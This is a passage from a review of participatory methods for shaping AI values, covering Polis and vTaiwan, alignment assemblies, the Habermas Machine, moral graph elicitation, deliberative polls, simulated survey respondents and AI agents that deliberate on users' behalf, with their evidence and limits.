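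In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose the better of two AI replies and then explained their choice on a new page, which sometimes showed the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details of the rejected reply. This fits the idea that people construct preferences when asked, but the page showed only one reply, so people may have had a real preference and forgotten which of the two unfamiliar replies they had chosen.

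Errors on close calls can do particular harm in training. Wu reversed the labels on 30% of the pairs in a preference dataset. The reward model kept most of what it had learned when the reversed pairs were the clearest ones, but almost nothing when they were the closest. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids close pairs by training and testing only on "much better" judgements. This excludes the cases that, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, are the most informative about where a person's judgement changes.

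### Ways to get steadier answers

The most direct remedy is to repeat the question. If each answer has an independent 14% chance of departing from a person's settled view, the majority of three answers will be wrong only about 5% of the time (3 × 0.14² × 0.86 + 0.14³ ≈ 0.053). This helps a developer who wants to model an individual, provided that person has a settled view. An organiser who only wants the group's majority should spend the same money on new people instead, but repeating questions for a small subset of participants is still useful for estimating how often answers flip. If the organiser finds that 14% flip at random, they can correct the 57.2% in the earlier example back to (0.572 − 0.14) / (1 − 0.28) = 60%. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repetition when questions are hard and the stakes are high.

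Another remedy is to offer an "unsure" option for people who see a tie. Six of the 20 kidney interviewees were uncertain about some of their decisions, and a forced choice would have hidden this. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to a survey can change the results dramatically, as the equal-treatment option did for the Moral Machine's questions. But an "unsure" option does not make the remaining answers stable. The trolley scale had a midpoint labelled "Neither", and 14% of ratings still switched sides, and another 11% moved onto or off the midpoint. Developers can also train models on the "unsure" answers people give. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that fine-tuning on a few examples often made language models' expressions of indecision more like people's.

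Organisers can also ask people to reflect before they answer. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) describes an early attempt to do this with a language model, using a dialogue system tested on 30 people. In the first of two studies, 21 participants watched a simulated agent pick apples near its neighbours' orchards and explained whether it was behaving respectfully. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then guessed what their verdicts depended on and suggested other considerations, such as whether the agent picked up litter. Participants could revise their explanations, which the system then used to predict their verdicts on new cases. In the second study, nine other people did the same with Moral Machine dilemmas.

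| Study | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful behaviour (21 people) | 68% correct | 59% correct |
| Moral Machine dilemmas (9 people) | 65% correct | 53% correct |

The gain may come from the full system having more of each person's words to work with, rather than from better-considered values. The version without reflection had only the explanations people gave before the system made its suggestions. Everyone judged the test cases after the whole conversation, so those explanations were out of date for anyone whose definition of respect had changed in response to the suggestions. Several participants said theirs had. A conversation of this kind can introduce new considerations as well as bring out ones the person already had.

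Reflection did not always produce the most accurate predictions either. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, an ordinary model trained on 30 answers from each of the nine participants was right 77% of the time, because they mostly agreed with one another. On respect, where definitions varied widely, a model trained on pooled answers did no better than chance.

More recently, Wu has suggested asking people how confident they are and having them state their criteria before they choose, but did not test either idea. Blair and colleagues did not ask their participants to judge the same cases again later, so their studies cannot show whether reflection makes answers more stable. A researcher could test this by having a random half of participants reflect before answering, then asking everyone the same questions again a week later. Even stable answers could rest on a misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues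 give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and who would pass every retest without answering the question the developer meant to ask.

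## Platforms where groups write, vote on and merge statements

In most of the studies so far, people worked alone, answering questions that researchers had written. Several platforms let participants propose their own statements and respond to one another's, and some also merge participants' views into a text that most of the group can accept. The best-known platform is Polis, open-source software that dates from 2012.

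### How Polis finds common ground

An organiser opens a Polis conversation with a short description of the topic and some "seed" statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* that leaving out reply threads makes it harder for individuals to take a conversation off topic.

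The software then summarises the votes in four steps.

1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, recording 1 for "agree", −1 for "disagree" and 0 for "pass". Many cells are empty, because few people vote on everything. The software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement, and leaves out most people who cast fewer than seven votes.
2. It reduces the table to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. Each participant becomes a point on a map, close to others who voted in a similar way.
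3. It sorts the points into two to five groups, choosing the number that makes the groups most compact and distinct.
4. It gives each statement a consensus score by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with it.

Suppose a conversation has a group of 80 people and a group of 20.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Agree overall | Consensus score |
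|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Like the bridging rule in the first section, the consensus score favours B, although a simple count ranks A first. Because the score is a product, strong support in one group cannot make up for very weak support in another, however large the first group is. (Polis actually adds 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes in each group, so that a statement without votes starts at one half. This changes the scores to 0.20 and 0.47.)

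### Taiwan and the alignment assemblies

Polis became well known through vTaiwan, a public consultation process that civic-minded programmers set up with Taiwan's government. Nearly 2,000 people, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, took part in a 2015 consultation on how the country should regulate Uber, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderators removed about half of the statements and the software dropped participants who had cast too few votes, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained.

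The participants split into a pro-Uber group and an anti-Uber group, but both wanted fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance. Agreement sometimes depended on wording. The anti-Uber group rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners but accepted that taxi services could improve. Small and colleagues argue that a poll with fixed questions could easily have missed such distinctions.

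vTaiwan followed the online votes with face-to-face discussions intended to lead to legislation, and Small and colleagues report that Polis has directly affected laws. The government later made it part of Join, a platform to which half of Taiwan's citizens subscribed.

In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project began to run similar exercises about AI, which it calls alignment assemblies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five:

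- With attendees of the White House's Summit for Democracy, on generative AI and the future of democracy.
- With OpenAI, on which AI risks the US public most wants measured, the pilot described in the first section.
- With Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, on copyright, bias and the use of AI in public services.
- With Creative Commons, on how the foundation should respond when developers train AI on work that carries its licences.
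- With Anthropic, on the principles an AI should follow. About 1,000 Americans took part through Polis, and Anthropic trained a model on the result.

The Anthropic assembly had the most concrete outcome. For the others, the list mainly describes plans, such as Taiwan's intention to incorporate the results into policy within a year, or refers to a report.

*Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 and found that almost all were variations on Polis. Many of the teams Moats and Ganguly spoke to had the impression that OpenAI was not very interested in the final results. The paper also cites Marci Harris of the civic technology company Popvox, who argues that an exercise without binding force is not democratic and amounts to "market research". By that standard, none of the company-sponsored exercises in this section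 is democratic, although their results may still be accurate.

vTaiwan has gone on to use Polis for AI regulation, and has added a second stage. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that the online votes produced five opinion groups. At a separate event in person, moderators invited people from different groups to explain their reasoning, and everyone then voted on the same statements again. The figure of five needs some caution, because it is the most that Polis can report.

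### How far to trust the groups and scores

In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with a total of 6.5 million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and its participants cast about 33 votes each.

**Missing votes.** In conversations where organisers kept adding participants' statements, the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements. Polis fills in the other 85% with averages, which would place almost everyone near the centre of the map. It corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(number of statements / number of votes cast), which is √(1 / 0.15) ≈ 2.6 for the median participant. The correction assumes that people's missing votes would resemble the ones they cast. But Polis tends to show divisive statements first, so the correction may push people too far apart,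 as Small and colleagues acknowledge.

Missing votes also affect the consensus score. If only three people in each of two groups have voted on a statement and all six agree, it scores (4/5) × (4/5) = 0.64. That is higher than the 0.47 for statement B, which 70 of 100 people support. Grossi points out that any summary of an incomplete table of votes relies on estimates, and finds almost no research on which algorithms these platforms should use.

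Early statements tend to collect more votes because early participants cannot vote on statements that nobody has written yet, and only 8.5% of participants return for a second session. Polis tries to correct this by giving new statements priority, but it also gives priority to statements that people agree with. If two statements have ten votes each and are otherwise alike, one with ten agreements is 121 times as likely to appear next as one with ten disagreements, because the software estimates their agreement rates as 11/12 and 1/12 and squares the ratio.

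This spares participants from reading many unpopular statements, but a good statement can disappear if its first few readers happen to dislike it. It may also make the public look more agreeable than it is. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes had more agreement than disagreement. A programming error made Polis show all statements with equal probability between March 2025 and July 2026, so researchers could estimate the effect by comparing conversations from that period with those from other periods.

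The final groups in Polis can depend on the order in which people voted, because Polis adjusts its previous groups whenever new votes arrive. Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone and got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations, usually a larger one. Neither number is necessarily right. Polis also always looks for at least two groups, so a report of two groups is weak evidence that the public is divided.

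The grouping can change which statement wins. Suppose statement C has the support of 65% of the group of 80 and statement D has 60%, while both have 70% of the group of 20. C scores 0.46 and D scores 0.42. Then suppose the software splits the 80 into two groups of 40. If all 40 people in one group and 12 in the other support C, while 24 in each support D, then C scores 1.0 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and D scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.25, so D now comes first even though nobody has changed a vote.

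**Moderation.** In about half of the conversations, new statements stayed hidden until a moderator approved them. Organisers rejected nearly half of all participants' statements, though the proportion was lower in a typical conversation. Among statements that had already received at least ten votes, agreement was 9 points lower for rejected statements than for comparable ones, mostly because more people had passed. This suggests that moderators were removing unclear or irrelevant statements more than unpopular opinions. The comparison does not cover statements rejected before anyone could vote.

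Organisers also influence the result by writing the seed statements that open the discussion. A majority agreed with 84% of participants' own statements, compared with 70% of the seeds. Using only the seeds would probably have revealed less common ground.

**Coordinated voting.** Polis usually recognises people by a cookie in their browser, so someone who deletes it can vote again as a new participant. Gelauff excluded two of the 271 conversations he collected over concerns about the integrity of the votes. These exclusions don't measure how common cheating is, because a careful campaign would leave few signs.

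The consensus score protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also makes small groups an attractive target, because anyone who can pass as a member gains more power over the result. If 20 fake participants copied the small group's usual votes, the software would probably place them in it. Their votes against statement B would cut its support in that group from 14 out of 20 to 14 out of 40. B's score would halve, from 0.49 to about 0.25, while its overall support would fall only from 70% to 58%.

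Despite these problems, the individual votes can still be useful, and Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis once voting has closed. Gelauff also describes a randomised trial by Venkat (2024) that showed a nationally representative sample different summaries of a discussion. People felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm, which selects statements by voting rules, than by the one from Polis.

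### The Habermas Machine

Participants in Polis cannot edit a statement, so two camps will find a compromise only if somebody happens to write one. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses language models to write the compromise. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

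Each discussion takes about 15 minutes and has the following steps.

1. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them.
3. The system holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings to choose the drafts it will show. The participants rank these, and the top-ranked draft becomes the group's first statement.
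4. Each person writes a critique of the statement. The system uses the critiques to write new drafts, and the group ranks those.
5. Everyone chooses between the first statement and the revised one.

The participants never speak to one another. In the simulated election, every participant's ranking counts equally, and the voting rule prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six in which one member acted as mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at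 summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority. The mediators were not professionals, so the result does not show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

Participants chose the statement revised using their critiques over the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had worked on it, so in another experiment the researchers asked 245 people to write critiques and then rank statements, only some of which took the critiques into account. Participants ranked those statements higher than the others.

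The discussions also changed opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, so a four-to-one split scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides moves a group of five by 40 points, so an 8-point rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five such groups. When another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not change, so exposure to other views does not explain the rise.

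A machine designed to win the widest approval could favour the majority. Tessler and colleagues tested this by converting opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning. The minority made up 29% of the average divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The process can therefore shrink a minority even when the statements represent it fairly.

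### The test on a representative sample

Most participants came from an online research platform. For a final test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits people for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions.

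Participants again endorsed the statements, and agreement rose about as much as before. Opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change.

The researchers found no significant link between the side the machine's statements favoured and the direction groups moved. But every group in the assembly used the machine, so the test cannot show whether ordinary discussion would have produced the same shifts. The assembly also had no expert testimony, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine does not inform participants. If everyone in a group shares a false belief, the statement may well repeat it.

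The assembly replicated the earlier results, but the same team ran it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) discuss the system's limits in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They warn that a statement written to please a group much larger than those in the experiments, which had up to five people, might be short and bland. A summary of 1,000 opinions would also be hard to check for accuracy. The second language model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, which would bias the simulated election against them.

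One proposal is to divide 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, find common ground at each table, and then merge the tables' statements in two further rounds. Participants could inspect the statements at every level. However, a view held by 100 of the 1,000 people would average only one supporter per table, so it could disappear in the first round if most tables left it out.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several other critics who question the goal. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not treat consensus as the aim of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of target, training data and voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic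 participation, which cannot form between people who never meet.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion. This answers part of the criticism, but it limits what a developer could do with the result. If a group endorses the statement "Some of us want a neutral assistant and others want a frank one", the developer still has to choose a default. The experiments covered British politics, so it is also unclear how well the method would work for rules about AI behaviour.

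### Moral graphs

Klingefjord and colleagues proposed moral graph elicitation, a method for finding the values behind people's opinions. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend expresses a value by checking that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but not by checking that it is open.

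A chatbot shows the participant a request that someone might send to an AI, such as a Christian girl's question about what to do about an unwanted pregnancy. It asks how the AI should respond, and then why. It uses the answers to write a "values card", which describes what the AI should pay attention to. Someone who begins with a pro-choice slogan might end up with a card about helping the girl find actions that affirm her autonomy. Someone who would tell her to obey a religious leader might end up with a card about helping her find people with more life experience. An assistant could act on both cards, even though the two people still disagree about abortion.

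Participants then compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that request. The results form the moral graph, in which each link records the request, the two cards and which card participants considered wiser. A developer could train a model to follow the cards judged wisest for each kind of request. Because each judgement applies to a particular context, a value preferred for requests about abortion can still rank below others for requests about parenting.

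Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Cards from people with relevant experience often ranked highest, although nobody had told the voters whom to treat as an expert. For the abortion request, for example, the top cards included some from women who had sought advice about an abortion.

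These figures are good evidence that participants accepted the process, but not that it would improve a chatbot, since the researchers left the training for later work. Moats and Ganguly doubt that such general values can guide a model. Republicans and Democrats might both accept that the wisdom of elders is important, but that does not settle how an AI should answer an everyday request.

The chatbot may also influence what it records. Moats and Ganguly quote a participant who wrote that a woman considering an abortion needs support, information about the medical help available, and freedom from pressure. The chatbot replied that the participant seemed to value letting others make decisions that reflect their own values. This summary is reasonable, but it kept the point about pressure and omitted the one about medical information. Participants can object to a summary, but many may accept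 one that sounds thoughtful, just as people in Wu's experiment rarely noticed the swapped replies.

The questions also affect the result. Asking which value is wiser assumes that people can rank values this way, and asking how an AI should respond makes it hard to say that it should not give such advice at all. Moats and Ganguly argue that every method of participation favours some people and some kinds of contribution. Researchers could measure the interviewer's influence by randomly assigning participants to chatbots with different instructions and comparing the graphs. If the same values won each time, the objection would be much weaker.

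### Deliberative polls on AI agents

A deliberative poll asks a representative sample of people for their opinions, gives them balanced information and time for discussion, and then asks them again. It is a practical attempt at the informed reflection discussed earlier.

In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. According to its report, *People Shaping AI*, the 503 participants came from nationally representative samples in the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants discussed the issues in small groups on an online platform with AI assistance, and put questions to experts.

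Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them in medicine or finance. But during the deliberations they became open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards, such as protecting privacy or getting the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to different cultures by asking users about their norms instead of guessing.

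The lab's announcement gives the direction of these views but no percentages. If the participants were divided evenly, each country's sample would have had about 250 people, with a margin of error of at least ±6 points, so small differences between the countries could be due to sampling error. As with survey panels, people who agree to spend hours discussing AI may also differ from those who decline.

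Random switching like that seen with the kidney patients would not explain this shift, because it should affect the averages before and after the discussion equally. The briefing, the experts and the other participants are more likely causes. But a different briefing might have changed people's views differently, for example if it had focused on cases where users approved an agent's mistakes without reading them.

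The forum suggests that some quick answers about AI are more incomplete than wrong. Suppose 30% of people would let an agent pay their bills unsupervised, and 65% would let it pay if they had to approve each payment. A survey that asks only "Should AI agents be able to pay bills?" could get any result from 30% to 65%, depending on which agent people imagine. A developer would build the wrong product by reading a low figure as a rejection of payments or a high one as permission to skip the approval step.

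Some of this can be fixed without deliberation. Once organisers have learned from a forum which safeguards matter to people, they can describe those safeguards in a survey question and put it to a much larger sample. Discussion is more useful earlier, when organisers do not yet know which conditions to ask about. It is also expensive, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that mass deliberation would become more realistic if an automated, AI-assisted moderator proved effective.

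## AI agents that take part on people's behalf

On the platforms in the previous section, people have to read, write or vote themselves. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, propose having an AI agent do this instead. People have time for only a few consultations, and many questions about AI are too technical to answer without training. Some decisions also depend on information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, goes further, proposing to give every citizen an agent that votes on every proposed law according to that citizen's preferences.

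An agent that takes part on someone's behalf speaks for a particular person, who has briefed it and may be able to check what it does. A simulated respondent is a language model that answers as, for example, a 45-year-old Catholic woman with a college degree, and no real person matching that description has to be involved. Digital twins fall in between, because researchers build them from a real person's records, such as earlier survey answers, but that person may have no further part in the process. Organisers use simulated respondents and twins openly, whereas the AI answers that contaminate survey panels are undisclosed.

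### Simulated respondents and real answers

In an early test, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, 2024) found that ChatGPT's average ratings of 11 social and political groups were close to those in a real survey. Newer models have since done poorly on broader tests.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a test on three surveys from early 2026. Pew created an AI twin of each respondent from their demographic profile and earlier answers, and ran the twins on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins' results were off by an average of 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions. On a question that divides the public evenly, a random sample of 11 people would typically be about as far off (0.8 × 0.5 / √11 ≈ 0.12). The twins' errors were larger for Republicans and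 Black adults.

The twins also agreed with one another too much. For example, 98% of them said China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real Americans, according to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026). They also missed changes in opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, while the twins' approval was 46% in both months. This is a serious weakness for questions about AI, where events may change people's minds after a model's training has ended.

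In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) examined differences between groups, using two US surveys and 14 models. They gave each model a person's demographic profile and eight earlier answers, then asked it to predict the person's other answers. For the typical open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), the predicted differences between groups were only about a fifth as large as the real ones. Models reproduced 76% of the real differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes, which are closer to what a survey of values would ask about.

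Some of the largest errors concerned race, religion and ethnic origin. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to say reducing economic inequality should not be a government priority, but seven of the 11 open-weight models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say the government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven models predicted the opposite.

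To see where the models' group differences came from, Wang and colleagues combined each person's earlier answers with someone else's demographic profile. In one of the surveys, the predictions reproduced 36% of the real group differences when sorted by the false profile, but only 12% when sorted by the person's true group. The models were therefore relying largely on the demographic profile. A twin can reproduce well-known differences between groups while using little of what the person said.

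In Pew's study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), the twins made the opposite error, exaggerating differences between groups. How researchers collect answers may explain part of the conflict. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of "agree" to everyone in one group and 40% to everyone in another. Averaging these probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, gives a gap of 20 points. If each twin instead gives its most likely answer, the gap is 100 points. Pew recorded one answer per twin, a method that Wang and colleagues say can make a common attitude look nearly unanimous.

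A simulation can also match the real totals for every question and still miss some people's combinations of views. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared respondents across sets of 100 answers. They measured the distance from the hardest-to-match real people to the most similar simulated respondent, and divided it by the equivalent distance to other real people. A score of 1 would mean that the simulation covers the population as well as a second human sample would. The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. Drawing each answer at random from the real totals for that question scored better, at 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, although access to those totals gave this method an advantage. A bridging rule like the one Polis uses cannot protect a group whose combination of views is missing from the simulation.

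Simulation is most tempting for small groups, but researchers have so few real answers from these groups that they can hardly tell whether the simulated ones are accurate. For example, a model can easily simulate a thousand Black Republicans, but one wave of a major US survey panel contains only about 30, as *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) points out.

Simulated respondents may still be useful for preparing a survey. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), they predicted fairly well which of 22 questions would get higher average answers (a correlation of 0.71). An organiser could use such predictions to drop questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way before asking real people the rest.

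### What a briefing adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how much people's own accounts of themselves improve a model's predictions about them. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys and repeated them two weeks later. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the participants' answers to questions the researchers had withheld from it.

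| Basis for the prediction | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting from demographic traits was hardly more accurate than assuming that everyone gives the most common answer. With the interview and survey answers, the model's accuracy came within 7 points of the consistency of people's own answers. Removing 80% of the interview transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the interview did not have to be long. But the interview and survey answers did not help predict what people did with real money in economic games, and the predicted answers still varied less than the real ones.

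In other studies, agents matched individuals less well. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found an average correlation of only 0.20 between a digital twin's answers and the real person's across 164 outcomes. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about their work and built agents to judge new product ideas for them. The agents' answers resembled the workers' as a group, but individual agents did not match the people they were based on. Park and colleagues may have had better results because their interviews covered much of the same ground as the questions. They estimated that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it in another four in ten. Someone briefing an agent on a new rule for AI may never have discussed anything like it, so an interview on that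 topic is probably more useful than a long general profile.

### Which agents get their way

An agent that negotiates for someone needs more than accurate knowledge of that person's views. Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago first studied such negotiation with agents representing invented people. In 1,000 trial discussions about rules for groups of AI agents, the participants agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest opportunity. The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which five agents divide a budget among four priorities. On the topic of AI and privacy, for example, the priorities include requiring consent for the use of personal data and limiting government surveillance. Another AI, the Policy Writer, drafts the budget and revises it after each round.

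Influence here means how similar the final budget is to the one the represented person wanted. If someone wants to split the budget 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group settles on 25% for each item, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 100 − 20 = 80.

Across 5,947 discussions, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions, as in conjoint analysis. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the preferred percentages, and when they spoke later in each round. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the other four models, and Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no difference. Exaggerating the preferred percentages worked less well than stating them honestly, but better than giving no numbers.

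In a repeat of the experiment using only Google's models, having an agent in the group raised the similarity between a person's own budget and the group's final budget by about 6 percentage points, from 68.8% to 75.0%.

| Change to the agent | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Writing about 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Lowest level of cooperation instead of highest | 3.1 points |
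| Stating preferred percentages | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |

Two people with equally strong views could get different results because one had told their agent to be brief and polite. Organisers could fix message lengths and rotate the speaking order, but making the agents equally stubborn would be harder. If everyone learned to ask for a stubborn agent, nobody would gain an advantage and the discussions might produce fewer compromises.

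### What people thought of their agents

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, for a preregistered study (one whose hypotheses the researchers record in advance). Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic:

- **Direct discussion:** the person joined the debate.
- **Representation:** an agent interviewed the person and then debated for them.
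- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget without any debate.

Most people preferred to take part themselves. On a ten-point scale, they gave direct discussion 7.6, representation 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, representation scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI, while direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. Agents therefore closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion (0.26 / 0.38). They closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

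The 68% depends on the measure used. The same calculation gives about 58% for the ten-point comparison and 40% for ratings that people gave during the discussions. In "direct discussion", one person debated with four AI agents, so the comparison doesn't include discussion between people. Some participants found it hard to keep up with the agents. When asked to choose between sending an agent and having a discussion with other humans, which nobody had experienced in the study, participants split evenly.

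Participants who received less cooperative agents liked representation more, relative to direct discussion, than others did. One participant with the opposite experience felt their agent had been "steamrolled". People may therefore choose the instructions that gave agents extra influence in the simulations. Participants saw this danger, and 80% were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

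### Habermolt: agents on a public website

Habermolt is a public website where agents debate for real users, who need not be present. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, explain how it works:

1. An agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of the user's views.
2. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows enough. The user can also send it to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews the user on that topic.
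3. The agent writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements that other agents have proposed, and may add one of its own.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method compares the statements in pairs and picks a winner. If one statement beats every other in these comparisons, it wins.

Like the Habermas Machine, the site produces a single group statement, but its discussions have no fixed end. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 discussions, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

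Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from memory than when they had interviewed the user on the topic. Low and colleagues measured similarity in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. Opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.745 from memory and 0.649 after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, produced opinions that were just as similar (0.747), so a single model's tendencies are unlikely to fully explain the similarity.

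Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete an interview may already have more unusual views. More varied opinions are also not necessarily more accurate, since people can sincerely agree. Still, the pattern matches the tests of simulated respondents, which also suggest that a model may give its own usual answer when it knows little about a person's view. A site full of such opinions could show a consensus that comes mainly from the models.

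### Does this count as participation?

Surveys based on digital twins have a problem with consent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the people in their data agreed to a survey without anticipating that their records would be passed to a language model. Removing names gives little protection, because in one of the surveys four demographic facts and eight answers were enough to single out 90% of the respondents.

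People who brief an agent agree to be represented, but it is less clear what they have agreed to. On Habermolt, users may not know about most of the discussions their agent joins. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that political consent has to be informed, and that nobody can commit to a process they do not understand. Voters don't know how their elected representatives reach decisions either, but they know roughly what to expect from a politician with a stated position, and can vote that politician out. A language model gives its user less predictability and control, and the user may not be able to verify that the system treated everyone's input equally. In the budget experiment, Claude's users had an advantage over Mistral's, a form of unequal control that few participants would notice.

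People must also be able to withdraw their consent. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes the consent of the governed as a continuing process that includes the power to revoke it. Habermolt supports this by letting users edit their agent's opinions and by sending a weekly email that asks them to review one of its actions. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Some of the rest may have been satisfied, but others probably never looked. Correcting the agent's memory affects only future discussions, so a user whose agent has misrepresented them in 20 earlier ones must find and fix each opinion separately.

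Involving people before a mistake happens may work better. The system in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) let a twin answer a survey question only when the model's confidence was above 75%, and passed the other 48.9% of questions to the person. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes substantial benefits even from an AI that only notifies people when a proposed law affects them. People would still decide for themselves, which avoids most objections to delegation but saves less time.

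Agents are hardest to correct when they handle confidential information. An agent could read a company's secret safety report and argue for its user's interests, but the user could not tell whether it had argued well without reading the report and a full record of the argument, which would also be confidential. Anthis and colleagues did not test this use, which would probably need an independent auditor with access to both the report and the record.

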